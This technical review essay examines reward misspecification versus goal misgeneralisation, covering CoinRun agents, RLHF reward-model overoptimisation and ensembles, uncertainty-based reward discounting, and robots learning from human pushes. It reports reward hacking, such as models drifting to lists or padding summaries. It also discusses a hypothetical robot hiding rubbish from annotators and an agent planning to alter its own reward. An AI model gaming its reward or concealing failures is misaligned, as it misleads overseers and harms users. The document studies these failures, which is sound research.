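Missing training data would not be mistaken for a wrong reward if it made agents act at random. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested whether it does. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested each agent for 100 episodes on every pair of objects from a set of 24, some with colours or shapes the agent had never seen.

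For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score $s$, so that the probability of choosing object $A$ over object $B$ was $\sigma(s_A - s_B)$, where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73 per cent of the rest, compared with half for guessing. Training had not required the agents to have consistent preferences between these objects.

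Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for colours and shapes that the second goal did not share. This is another way to misdiagnose a reward. If an agent trained first on diamonds and then on crosses still prefers diamonds, an engineer who examines only the second reward function will not find the cause.

It is hard to predict which feature an agent will learn to pursue. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time.

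### A visible level and an unknown environment

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of how missing levels affect an agent. In a fully observed task, the agent can see everything about the current state that matters for its decision. Ghosh and colleagues argue that limited training makes such a task partly observed, because many possible environments fit the training levels and the agent cannot see which one it is in.

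In their simplest example, the agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and guesses what it is until it is right. Each wrong guess earns −1, and the correct one earns 0 and ends the episode. With enough training, an agent learns the right label for every training picture, so it never needs a plan for what to do after a mistake. When a standard Q-learning agent mislabelled a new picture, it gave the same wrong answer at every later step.

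Suppose that, given the training pictures, a new picture has a 60 per cent chance of showing a T-shirt and a 40 per cent chance of showing a coat. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that is wrong at every step has a return of $-1 - 0.9 - 0.81 - \dots = -10$. The table compares three strategies.

| Strategy | Return if it is a T-shirt | Return if it is a coat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "T-shirt" | 0 | −10 | −4 |
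| Choose between the two at random each time | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.91 |
| Answer "T-shirt", then "coat" | 0 | −1 | −0.4 |

The third strategy is best because it uses the feedback from the first guess. Standard training produces the first strategy, since the best policy for a fully observed task doesn't need memory or randomness. In the experiment, agents that guessed at random or by elimination after a mistake did better on new pictures than the original agent, although all three did equally well in training.

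Ghosh and colleagues express this as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observed Markov decision process created by the agent's own ignorance. Let $D$ be the training data and $P(M \mid D)$ the probability that the true environment is $M$. At the start of each episode, chance draws an environment from this distribution, and the agent sees the state but not which environment it is in. If $J_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, the best policy maximises

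$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\left[J_M(\pi)\right].$$

Provided that the prior behind $P(M \mid D)$ is right, this policy also has the highest expected return at test time.

The moved coin fits this account. The training levels are consistent with an environment that rewards touching the coin and with one that rewards reaching the end of the level. The agent sees the whole scene but cannot tell which environment it is in. A policy that allowed for both would touch the coin on the way, which would take a short detour at most, and continue to the wall if the level did not end. The trained agent instead behaves as if only reaching the end could bring the reward.

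Calculating the distribution exactly is impossible in most interesting problems. In *Why generalization in RL is difficult*, a blog post about the paper, Ghosh (2021) describes a crude approximation called LEEP, which trains an ensemble of policies on resampled sets of training levels. On four games from the collection that includes CoinRun, LEEP generalised better than PPO, a standard algorithm that Langosco and colleagues also used.

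### Where specification failure ends

Langosco et al. and Shah et al. regard the CoinRun reward as correct, so they don't attribute the failure to it. Burton and Herd treat training data as an implicit specification, so in their view, leaving out training levels with moved coins would also be a specification failure.

The disagreement is partly about what "the reward" means. The program's reward function gives 10 points for reaching the coin, wherever it is. But the agent only receives individual rewards, and in training those fit "reach the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. Shah and colleagues therefore describe the feedback as underspecified, not incorrect. At the fork, however, the reward function itself was underspecified.

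Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, locates the fault inside the agent. In his account, specification gaming occurs when the reward function rewards something the programmer did not want, while goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent plans with learned value estimates that depart from the reward function in unfamiliar situations. He compares goal misgeneralisation to people whose learned values lead them to avoid ever trying an addictive drug, even though their brain's reward system would favour taking it.

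Byrnes's account also shows a limit of the remedy that worked in CoinRun. The reward can correct an agent's estimates after the agent has carried out a bad plan, but he points out that this is too late for some plans, such as one to change the reward function itself.

The CoinRun agent does not fit his description perfectly. Langosco and colleagues separately examined the actor, the part of the agent's network that chooses moves, and the critic, the part that estimates value. The coin's presence made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, which were highest when the agent was touching the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it all 114 times. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different wrong goals, so the critic's estimates alone do not explain what the agent did.

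The boundary is harder to draw when the reward itself is learned. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that infers Alice's preferences from two flight bookings. Both times, she chose the only nonstop flight. She also likes cheap daytime flights, but her choices are equally consistent with liking expensive night flights, and the assistant infers the latter. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. Yet the assistant has learned a wrong reward function, and any agent trained on it would have a misspecified reward. More examples of Alice's choices would correct the mistake, so data about the reward were also missing.

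Sometimes nobody knows enough about the training to classify a failure. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human judgements, gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions, so it learned to be informative from harmless ones and answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told the people judging the answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, in which case the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the judges had disagreed with one another.

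In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut argues that no reward function designed or learned in advance can cover every change an agent will meet. His example is a robot that learns to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop and later finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three are consistent with its training. Adding vases to the training data would settle this case, but new situations will keep arising that did not exist when the designers trained the robot.

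The argument is convincing for rewards learned from examples, but a handwritten reward does score the broken vase, if only by omitting a penalty. If "specification failure" covers only rewards that are wrong in situations the agent has trained on, it excludes the vase and the lava, which puts them in the same category as the coin. Counting every gap in the training data as a specification failure also groups them together. Yet more levels are enough to fix the coin problem, because the reward function is already correct there, whereas for the vase someone must first decide what the correct reward is.

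It therefore seems more useful to ask whether the reward function, as written, would score the new situation as the designers want. By that standard, the moved coin is a case of missing data. The test with a yellow gem and a red line is not clearly such a case, because the training reward was for a yellow line and the test contained none. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation only if the agent is meant to collect lines.

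### Asking for help when the coin has moved

If several goals fit the training data, agents in an ensemble might pursue different ones, and their disagreement would expose the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues suggest keeping all the functions that do well in training and deferring to people when the functions disagree. They warn that requiring every function to agree could be too cautious.

The opposite problem may occur in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with different random seeds consistently misgeneralised. Running to the right is probably easier to learn than finding a coin, so every member of an ensemble is likely to learn to run to the right.

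Plaut reports a direct test from a 2026 paper by Czempin and colleagues. At each step, a CoinRun agent could continue or ask for help. If it asked, a mentor who knew the right goal took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared methods of deciding when to ask by their average return at a given rate of requests. An ensemble did no better than asking at random at the start of a level, and neither did methods that check for unusual images or unusual activity inside the network. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those the methods were developed for.

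*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* proposes combining disagreement with a measure of how familiar the situation is, which ranked prediction errors better than disagreement alone. This remedy may also be limited in CoinRun, because a level with the coin in the middle looks familiar in almost every other respect.

Two simple rules did beat random asking at the start. One asks when the probability of the agent's most likely action falls below a threshold, so the network's uncertainty was of some use. The other asks with a fixed probability at every step. If that probability is 1 per cent, an agent that finds the coin in 50 steps has a 39 per cent chance of asking, while one that waits at the wall until the 1,000-step limit is almost certain to ask. This second rule works only because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches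 the wrong goal, which would leave it no time to wait and ask.

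## Reward models trained on human preferences

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI had people compare the model's answers, then trained a network to predict which answers they would prefer. This network, the reward model, supplied the reward for reinforcement learning in place of a hand-written reward function. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model is learned from human comparisons, so it can have two faults. It may have been trained on too few comparisons, or the comparisons may not express what people want.

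### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_2$ is

$$P(y_2 \text{ preferred to } y_1 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance if the difference is 1 and a 95 per cent chance if it is 3. Training adjusts the network $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

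The preference probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change them. Such an offset is harmless in a single reward model, but the lowest score in an ensemble is meaningless if each member has a different zero point. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two rewards in each pair towards zero.

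There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, usually to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy under this objective multiplies the original probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

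### Too few comparisons, or the wrong ones

Suppose a prompt has a short, correct answer and a long answer with a mistake. The designers want the correct one, but 60 per cent of people pick the long one because it looks thorough. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model scores the long answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. With only ten, the majority favours the short answer about one time in six. Reward models trained on different sets of ten would therefore sometimes rank the two answers differently, but with ten thousand comparisons each, they would all score the wrong answer higher.

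If everyone prefers the correct answer but one label in four is wrong because of random slips, a reward model trained on enough comparisons still scores the correct answer higher, by $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$. More data can therefore correct for random slips but not for a shared bias, which is a problem with the specification. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) puts the usual rate of agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 per cent, but that rate alone does not show how much of the disagreement comes from slips.

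People can also give sensible answers to a different question from the one that matters for training the reward model. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves how badly this can turn out in a three-state example. In a version with invented details, an agent earns nothing at home, loses 1 point for each step in a ticket queue and earns 10 points at a concert, then goes home. When it tries to leave home, it finds a queue one time in ten. The best policy earns 0.75 points per step on average.

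If judges rate each state by where it leads, they will prefer queueing to sitting at home. Even with unlimited comparisons, all made carefully, the learned reward equals each state's long-run value, apart from a constant. If we set home to 0, the queue gets 7.5 and the concert 9.25. An agent that maximises this reward stays in the queue forever, because going to the concert means going home afterwards, and it loses a point of true reward at every step.

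### Optimising a reward model too far

The classic experiments on overoptimisation isolate the errors that more data can fix. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

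The gold score rose at first and later fell, although the proxy score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, these curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ describes the early gains, and $b$ describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces them. For example, in best-of-$n$ sampling with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$ and falls back to zero at $d = 4$. Halving $b$ moves the peak to $d = 4$ and doubles its height. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses and then checked it on samples of up to 60,000, so the larger samples tested a prediction.

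To study the effect of data, they varied the number of comparisons used to train a proxy with 12 million parameters. More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, however, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Four times as much new data helped substantially, but going over the same data four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, so the proxy had lacked information rather than training time.

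The coefficients followed a less clean pattern for data than for model size, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues identified no explicit law for the amount of preference data. Larger proxies also led to less overoptimisation, which suggests that model inadequacy contributes to the problem as well as missing data.

New comparisons should help most if they cover the kinds of answers the language model has started to write. In Gao and colleagues' example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model infers that length is good without limit. If developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model $k$ times during training, the reinforcement learning formula predicts a gain of $b\,d \log k$ at the same final distance. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction under simplifying assumptions and did not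 test it.

Every label in these experiments matches the true reward by design. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because it leaves out a second source of overoptimisation, the mismatch between labels and what people intend. The finding that more data helps therefore applies to correct labels.

### Why a low average error is not enough

Even with correct labels, a reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour. Fluri, Lang and colleagues prove this for any fixed level of average error above zero in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). They use the expected error over the whole data distribution, so the result does not depend on an unlucky sample.

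Suppose a bad policy has a regret of at least $L$, and the training data put a total probability of less than $\varepsilon$ on the state-action pairs it visits. Then some reward model makes this policy optimal while having an average error below $\varepsilon$, measured as a share of the true reward's range. One such model matches the true reward everywhere except on the pairs the bad policy visits, where it gives the maximum reward. The model's average error stays below $\varepsilon$ because the data almost never include those pairs. Under this model, the bad policy earns the maximum at every step, so no other policy can beat it.

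This worst-case result shows that such a reward model exists, not that training will produce it. Optimisation makes the worst case more relevant, though, because the policy searches for high scores and finds them where the reward model overestimates the reward.

The paper also has a positive half. If the data give every state-action pair some probability, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. A simple bound shows the roles of more and broader data. Let $p$ be the probability of the rarest pair and $\varepsilon$ the average absolute error, this time in points. The error on any one pair is then at most $\varepsilon/p$, and a policy that is optimal under the learned reward has a regret of at most

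$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{p\,(1-\gamma)}.$$

More data of the same kind can reduce $\varepsilon$ but leave $p$ unchanged, while broader data raise $p$. For language, the bound is too loose to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 words, so $p$ cannot exceed about $10^{-94}$. In practice, the error depends on how well the reward model generalises. If the labels are biased, the error relative to the intended reward need not approach zero.

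A KL penalty limits the damage only if it is strong enough. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad and the reward model overrates it by 5 points, while correctly scoring all others 0. The average error is only 0.005, but the optimised policy produces the bad response 13 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 96 per cent of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. Fluri and colleagues prove that similar problems persist under this kind of penalty. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore measures the true reward that the resulting policy earns instead of ordinary prediction error.

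### Errors that an ensemble can catch

If reward models make different mistakes, comparing them should expose some of the overrated responses. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of combining the scores $R_i$ of an ensemble: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance,

$$\bar R - \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}(R_i).$$

The table applies them to invented scores from ten reward models, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

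| | Good answer | Bad answer that eight models overrate | Bad answer that all ten overrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | ten of 1 | eight of 2, two of −2 | ten of 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Lowest score | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1 | −0.08 | 2 |

Averaging still ranks the first bad answer above the good one, while the two cautious rules rank it below. All three rules rank the second bad answer above the good one because nothing in the scores indicates the mistake.

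Coste and colleagues used Gao and colleagues' approach with public models. The language model had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, which differed only in the starting weights of their final layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons.

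With best-of-$n$ sampling from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent with the mislabelled data. The cautious rules showed no overoptimisation, but averaging did when labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its performance.

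The variance within the ensemble suggests why this worked. In the runs with mislabelled data, reinforcement learning on the average score increased the variance about 2.5 times, as the language model drifted towards responses on which the reward models disagreed. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20 per cent.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, later derived all three rules from one formula. For an ensemble of $K$ members, it is

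$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-R_i/\beta}\right).$$

A very large $\beta$ gives the average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. If the uncertainty about the reward is normally distributed, the formula becomes the average minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, so $\lambda$ doesn't need to be tuned separately. The variance rule can be inaccurate when the scores are skewed. For the first bad answer in the table, $\beta = 0.25$ gives −3.92, which is lower than any of the ten scores, while the full formula gives about −1.6.

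Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule as the default, since little can be learned from a small ensemble about the exact shape of the distribution. Even the variance has a relative error of about 71 per cent with five members. They add that the penalty is useful only if the variance tracks true epistemic uncertainty. Their paper is a derivation without experiments, so it explains what each rule assumes but not how often those assumptions hold.

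### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, reached a less hopeful conclusion than Coste and colleagues. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained language model would make the same mistakes. They therefore pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained each one five times on the reward data, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

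On held-out data similar to their training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points. They differed much more on the responses that optimisation favoured. On two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and acting as a helpful assistant, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time.

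Ensembles performed better when their reward models differed in pretraining. For the largest models on the summary task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat those of the original policy 85.3 per cent of the time on average. An ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining reached 87.3 per cent, and one whose five members were pretrained separately reached 90 per cent. Coste and colleagues used ensembles with shared pretraining, which take less compute to train.

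Reward hacking continued all the same. Eisenstein and colleagues looked at what the language models wrote after reinforcement learning and found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

| Task | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Helpful assistant | Answers in list form rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to about 50 per cent |
| Reddit summaries | Length doubled, and so did the longest passage in common with the original post |
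| Factually accurate summaries | Summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers |

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. Reinforcement learning can push responses into regions where all members make the same extrapolation error. The members then agree for much the same reason as the ten agents that all took the wet route, except that here the reward is also an estimate.

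The three habits probably do not all have the same cause. In the assistant data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. Comparisons with many more lists might have corrected the reward models. Preferred Reddit summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and the reward models seem to have greatly exaggerated this mild preference. Comparisons with very long summaries might also help, but only if people rate those summaries lower.

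The third habit looks more like the result of a wrong reward. The models for that task learned to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. A short, vague summary has fewer chances for error, so it may deserve its high score. More labels of this kind would not teach a reward model that readers also want the numbers. The ensemble's confidence is high for all three habits, so it does not distinguish between them.

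Evaluations can also miss shared errors. Eisenstein and colleagues first scored the results with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. They found more reward hacking when they used a separate language model that had not seen those data to compare responses. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, whereas Coste and colleagues measured policies during training, when a policy might not yet have fully exploited its reward model. This may explain some of the difference between the two papers.

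### Discounting uncertain rewards

One way to look beyond the ensemble is to measure disagreement among people as well. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines the two. The first signal, $\sigma_m$, is the standard deviation of five estimates of an action's Q-value. The second, $\sigma_h$, is the standard deviation of the rewards that three annotators assign to it. With $\mu$ as the average Q-value estimate, the agent picks the action with the highest score

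$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda\,(w_m \sigma_m + w_h \sigma_h)}.$$

In the experiments, $\lambda$ is 2 and both weights are 0.5, so the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. An action worth 4 with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each signal scores 2. When values are negative, uncertainty raises the score, so an action worth −4 with the same standard deviations scores −2. Singha's proofs that uncertainty always lowers the score cover only positive values.

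The main tests take place in gridworlds where the goal pays 10 points, each step costs 0.1 and "trap" squares pay a deceptive 4 points. On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes, and Singha's agent 274 times, a reduction of 93.6 per cent. (Another table in the paper gives 141 and 10 for the same grid size and number of episodes.)

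On a smaller grid, trap visits fell from 16.2 per episode to about zero. The agent's true return there was −4.0, which equals the total penalty for 40 steps at 0.1 points each, so it may have avoided the trap without reaching the goal. But the reported observed return of 9.1 suggests that it did reach the goal. Singha gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, although the difference between 9.1 and −4.0 is 13.1. With a gap of 13.1, the method reduces the standard agent's gap by 83 per cent, not the reported 95.9 per cent.

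The method rests on an explicit assumption. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the proxy reward and the true reward, then

$$\mathbb{E}[|\Delta|] \le f(\sigma_m, \sigma_h),$$

where $f$ increases with both kinds of uncertainty. In words, the reward can be badly wrong only where the networks or the annotators disagree.

The gridworld experiments build in much of this assumption. The three annotators are simulated, and the third one's ratings have random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 on trap squares and 0.2 elsewhere. Typical disagreement among the three is therefore about 0.6 on trap squares and 0.2 on other squares. This disagreement warns the agent where the reward is wrong because the simulation adds more noise to the ratings there.

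Discounting by the ensemble's $\sigma_m$ alone cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, while discounting by $\sigma_h$ alone cut them to 9. But Singha reports that $\sigma_m$ tends to fall as the agent gets to know the grid, while $\sigma_h$ stays high at the trap, and credits $\sigma_h$ with preventing a relapse. Lasting protection would then depend on the annotators continuing to disagree about the trap.

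Suppose instead that a cleaning robot can take rubbish out or hide it under a rug, and that annotators judge the result from photographs of the floor. The photographs don't show the rubbish under the rug, so all the annotators give hiding it the same high rating. Hiding the rubbish ends the episode, so the value of that action equals its reward. The figures are invented.

| | Take it out | Hide it |
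|---|---|---|
| Average estimate $\mu$ | 3 | 4 |
| Disagreement among networks $\sigma_m$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Disagreement among annotators $\sigma_h$ | 0.2 | 0 |
| Score $J$ | 2.14 | 4 |
| Intended reward | 3 | −6 |

The discount increases the lead for hiding the rubbish from 1 point to 1.86. It penalises the honest action for a little harmless disagreement but does not penalise the mistake. More photographs would only confirm the ratings.

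The reward for hiding is wrong by 10 points where both uncertainties are zero. For the assumption to hold, $f(0,0)$ must be at least 10, and since $f$ is increasing, $f$ must be at least 10 everywhere. The bound would then be true but useless, because it would allow an error of 10 points for every action, including the safe ones. Singha acknowledges that biased feedback could cause systematic errors that are hard to detect, and that annotators who share a prejudice would pass it on to the agent.

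### Penalties that do not rely on disagreement

Much recent work keeps the ensemble and changes how it is built or used. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses reward uncertainty from ensembles or prompted language models in policy optimisation. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews designs that reduce computation by having the members share most of their network, and notes that ensembles often still add computation during training or use. Sharing more of the network reduces computation, but Eisenstein and colleagues' evidence suggests that it may also make the members' errors more alike.

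Caution at one stage of training may not carry over to the next. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first train conservatively on a fixed set of data and then continue learning from their own outputs. It argues that conservative early training can amplify reward hacking once the model reaches responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, even though one would expect a model that starts the second stage closer to its original policy to be safer.

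*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes unfamiliar responses. It compares the internal features of a response with those of responses from the language model before reinforcement learning, and lowers the reward as they diverge. This could catch an error that a whole ensemble shares, because an unfamiliar response is penalized even if every reward model scores it highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses the same shift by reweighting the existing comparisons when it refits the reward model, so that those most relevant to the current policy count more. This can make better use of the comparisons, but it cannot change which response people preferred.

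A penalty on unfamiliar responses can also miss a change in how often a familiar format appears. About one in twelve answers in Eisenstein and colleagues' assistant data was already a list, so a single new list would not look unusual. Someone would have to count the lists across many answers to notice that half of the answers now took that form.

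## Human corrections that a robot cannot explain

A person can correct a robot arm that is doing a task badly by pushing it. The push is evidence about the intended reward, but the robot can use it well only if its candidate rewards include something close to that reward. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away from her body while it is carrying a cup. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its distance from people. Her push also lowers the arm slightly, so the robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table and carries it low for the rest of the trip.

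A robot can make this mistake even if it tracks its uncertainty about the reward. In inverse reward design, for example, the robot holds a probability distribution over candidate rewards, but Bobu and colleagues point out that such methods assume that one of the candidates is correct.

### How well a push fits the robot's features

The robot's objective is a weighted sum of features, written here as a cost to be kept low. Let $\Phi_R$ be the feature totals along the planned path and $\Phi_H$ the totals along the path after the push. An ordinary learner changes its weights $\theta$ by

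$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha(\Phi_H - \Phi_R),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. Any change in a known feature therefore changes its weight, whether or not the person meant it to.

The remedy uses a Boltzmann model of human choice, in which a person picks the push $u$ with probability

$$P(u \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\,(\theta^\top \Phi_H + \lambda \|u\|^2)\right).$$

The first term in the bracket is the cost of the resulting path and the second is the effort of pushing. As in inverse reward design, a low $\beta$ means nearly random choices, but here the robot estimates $\beta$ from the push instead of treating it as fixed. If the push looks random under every candidate reward, the set of candidates is probably missing something the person cares about.

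Estimating $\beta$ and $\theta$ together is too slow for a moving robot, so Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut. They compare the push $u$ with $u^*$, the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)},$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push.

Suppose a push has two components, down and away from the person, and each unit of push changes the matching feature by one unit. The woman pushes 3 units away and 1 unit down, for a squared effort of 10. If height is the robot's only feature, a push of 1 unit straight down would have produced the same change in height with a squared effort of 1, so $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 9) \approx 0.11$. Someone who wants the cup lower might push 3 units down and half a unit away, for a squared effort of 9.25. A push of 3 units straight down has a squared effort of 9, so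 $\hat\beta = 2/(2 \times 0.25) = 4$.

Suppose the robot also has a second feature, distance from the person. Bobu and colleagues estimate $\hat\beta$ separately for each feature because people tend to change more than one by accident. For the woman's push, $\hat\beta$ is still 0.11 for height but $2/(2 \times 1) = 1$ for distance, so the robot should learn mainly about distance.

The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $w$ that its features explain the push, and scales the update accordingly:

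$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\, w\,(\Phi_H - \Phi_R).$$

(In the full method, $w$ also depends on the new weights, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically.) With $\alpha = 0.5$, the ordinary learner raises the weight on height by 0.5 after the woman's push. If $w$ is 0.1, the cautious learner raises it by only 0.05. After the deliberate push downwards, with $w$ at 0.9, the ordinary learner raises it by 1.5 and the cautious learner by 1.35.

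### Tests with people and a robot arm

To find out what values of $\hat\beta$ to expect, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed robot arm once as it carried a cup. Each push was meant to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from the person. The researchers calculated what $\hat\beta$ would have been if the robot's model had included different subsets of these features. The value was significantly higher when the model included the feature the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the model left that feature out, $\hat\beta$ was close to zero, but the push still changed the included features enough to mislead an ordinary learner.

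In the main study, 12 people with no experience of the robot corrected it in four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Within each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in only one task. Each participant tried both learners without knowing how they worked.

The cautious learner had significantly lower regret when the feature was missing (p = 0.001), with regret measured as the difference in features between the robot's path and the one participants were told to teach. Regret did not differ significantly when the feature was present (p = 0.9991), though 12 participants are too few to rule out a small loss. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious method. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0046 for that result, but its F-ratio and degrees of freedom correspond to about 0.02.

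Lower regret here means that the robot did less damage to the parts of the task it already had right, but it still could not learn what the person wanted. In a longer paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification when $\beta$ is low for every candidate, and that an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction seems risky, because a robot whose designers forgot to account for faces would ignore a person who kept pushing its arm away from her face.

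### A clumsy person or a missing feature

A low $\hat\beta$ can have more than one cause. In the two-direction example, suppose a clumsy person wants the cup lower and pushes 2 units down but also 3 units sideways. The wasted effort is again 9, so $\hat\beta$ is 0.11, the same as for the woman who wanted the cup away from her. The robot can represent height, so it should learn from the clumsy push, but the low $\hat\beta$ will make it mostly ignore the push.

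Repeated pushes can distinguish the clumsy person from the woman. Suppose the clumsy person pushes 2 units down every time, with sideways errors of 3, −3, 2 and −2. The woman pushes 3 units away every time, with downward parts of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5. Over four pushes, the clumsy person's downward parts add up to 8, while the woman's cancel out. The correction method does not use this pattern, because it calculates $\hat\beta$ separately for each push.

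The 2020 paper does pool evidence in its experiments with demonstrations, where a person guides the arm through the whole task. The robot considered 19 weightings of three features (efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop), each with nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people gave one demonstration for each aim.

When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the robot's features, a single demonstration left the probability spread almost evenly over all 19 weightings, with nearly all of it on low values of $\beta$. The even spread alone would look like a lack of data. But after all 12 demonstrations, even more of the probability was on the lowest values of $\beta$, so more data of this kind increased the robot's confidence that none of its candidates fitted.

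The result was the opposite when the task was to keep the cup close to the table. The robot had the right feature, but its formula favoured dropping to the table at once, while most people lowered the arm gradually. One demonstration was inconclusive, but from 12 together the robot inferred the correct weighting with a reasonably high $\beta$. So if the features are adequate and people are merely imprecise, pooling demonstrations should make one weighting stand out.

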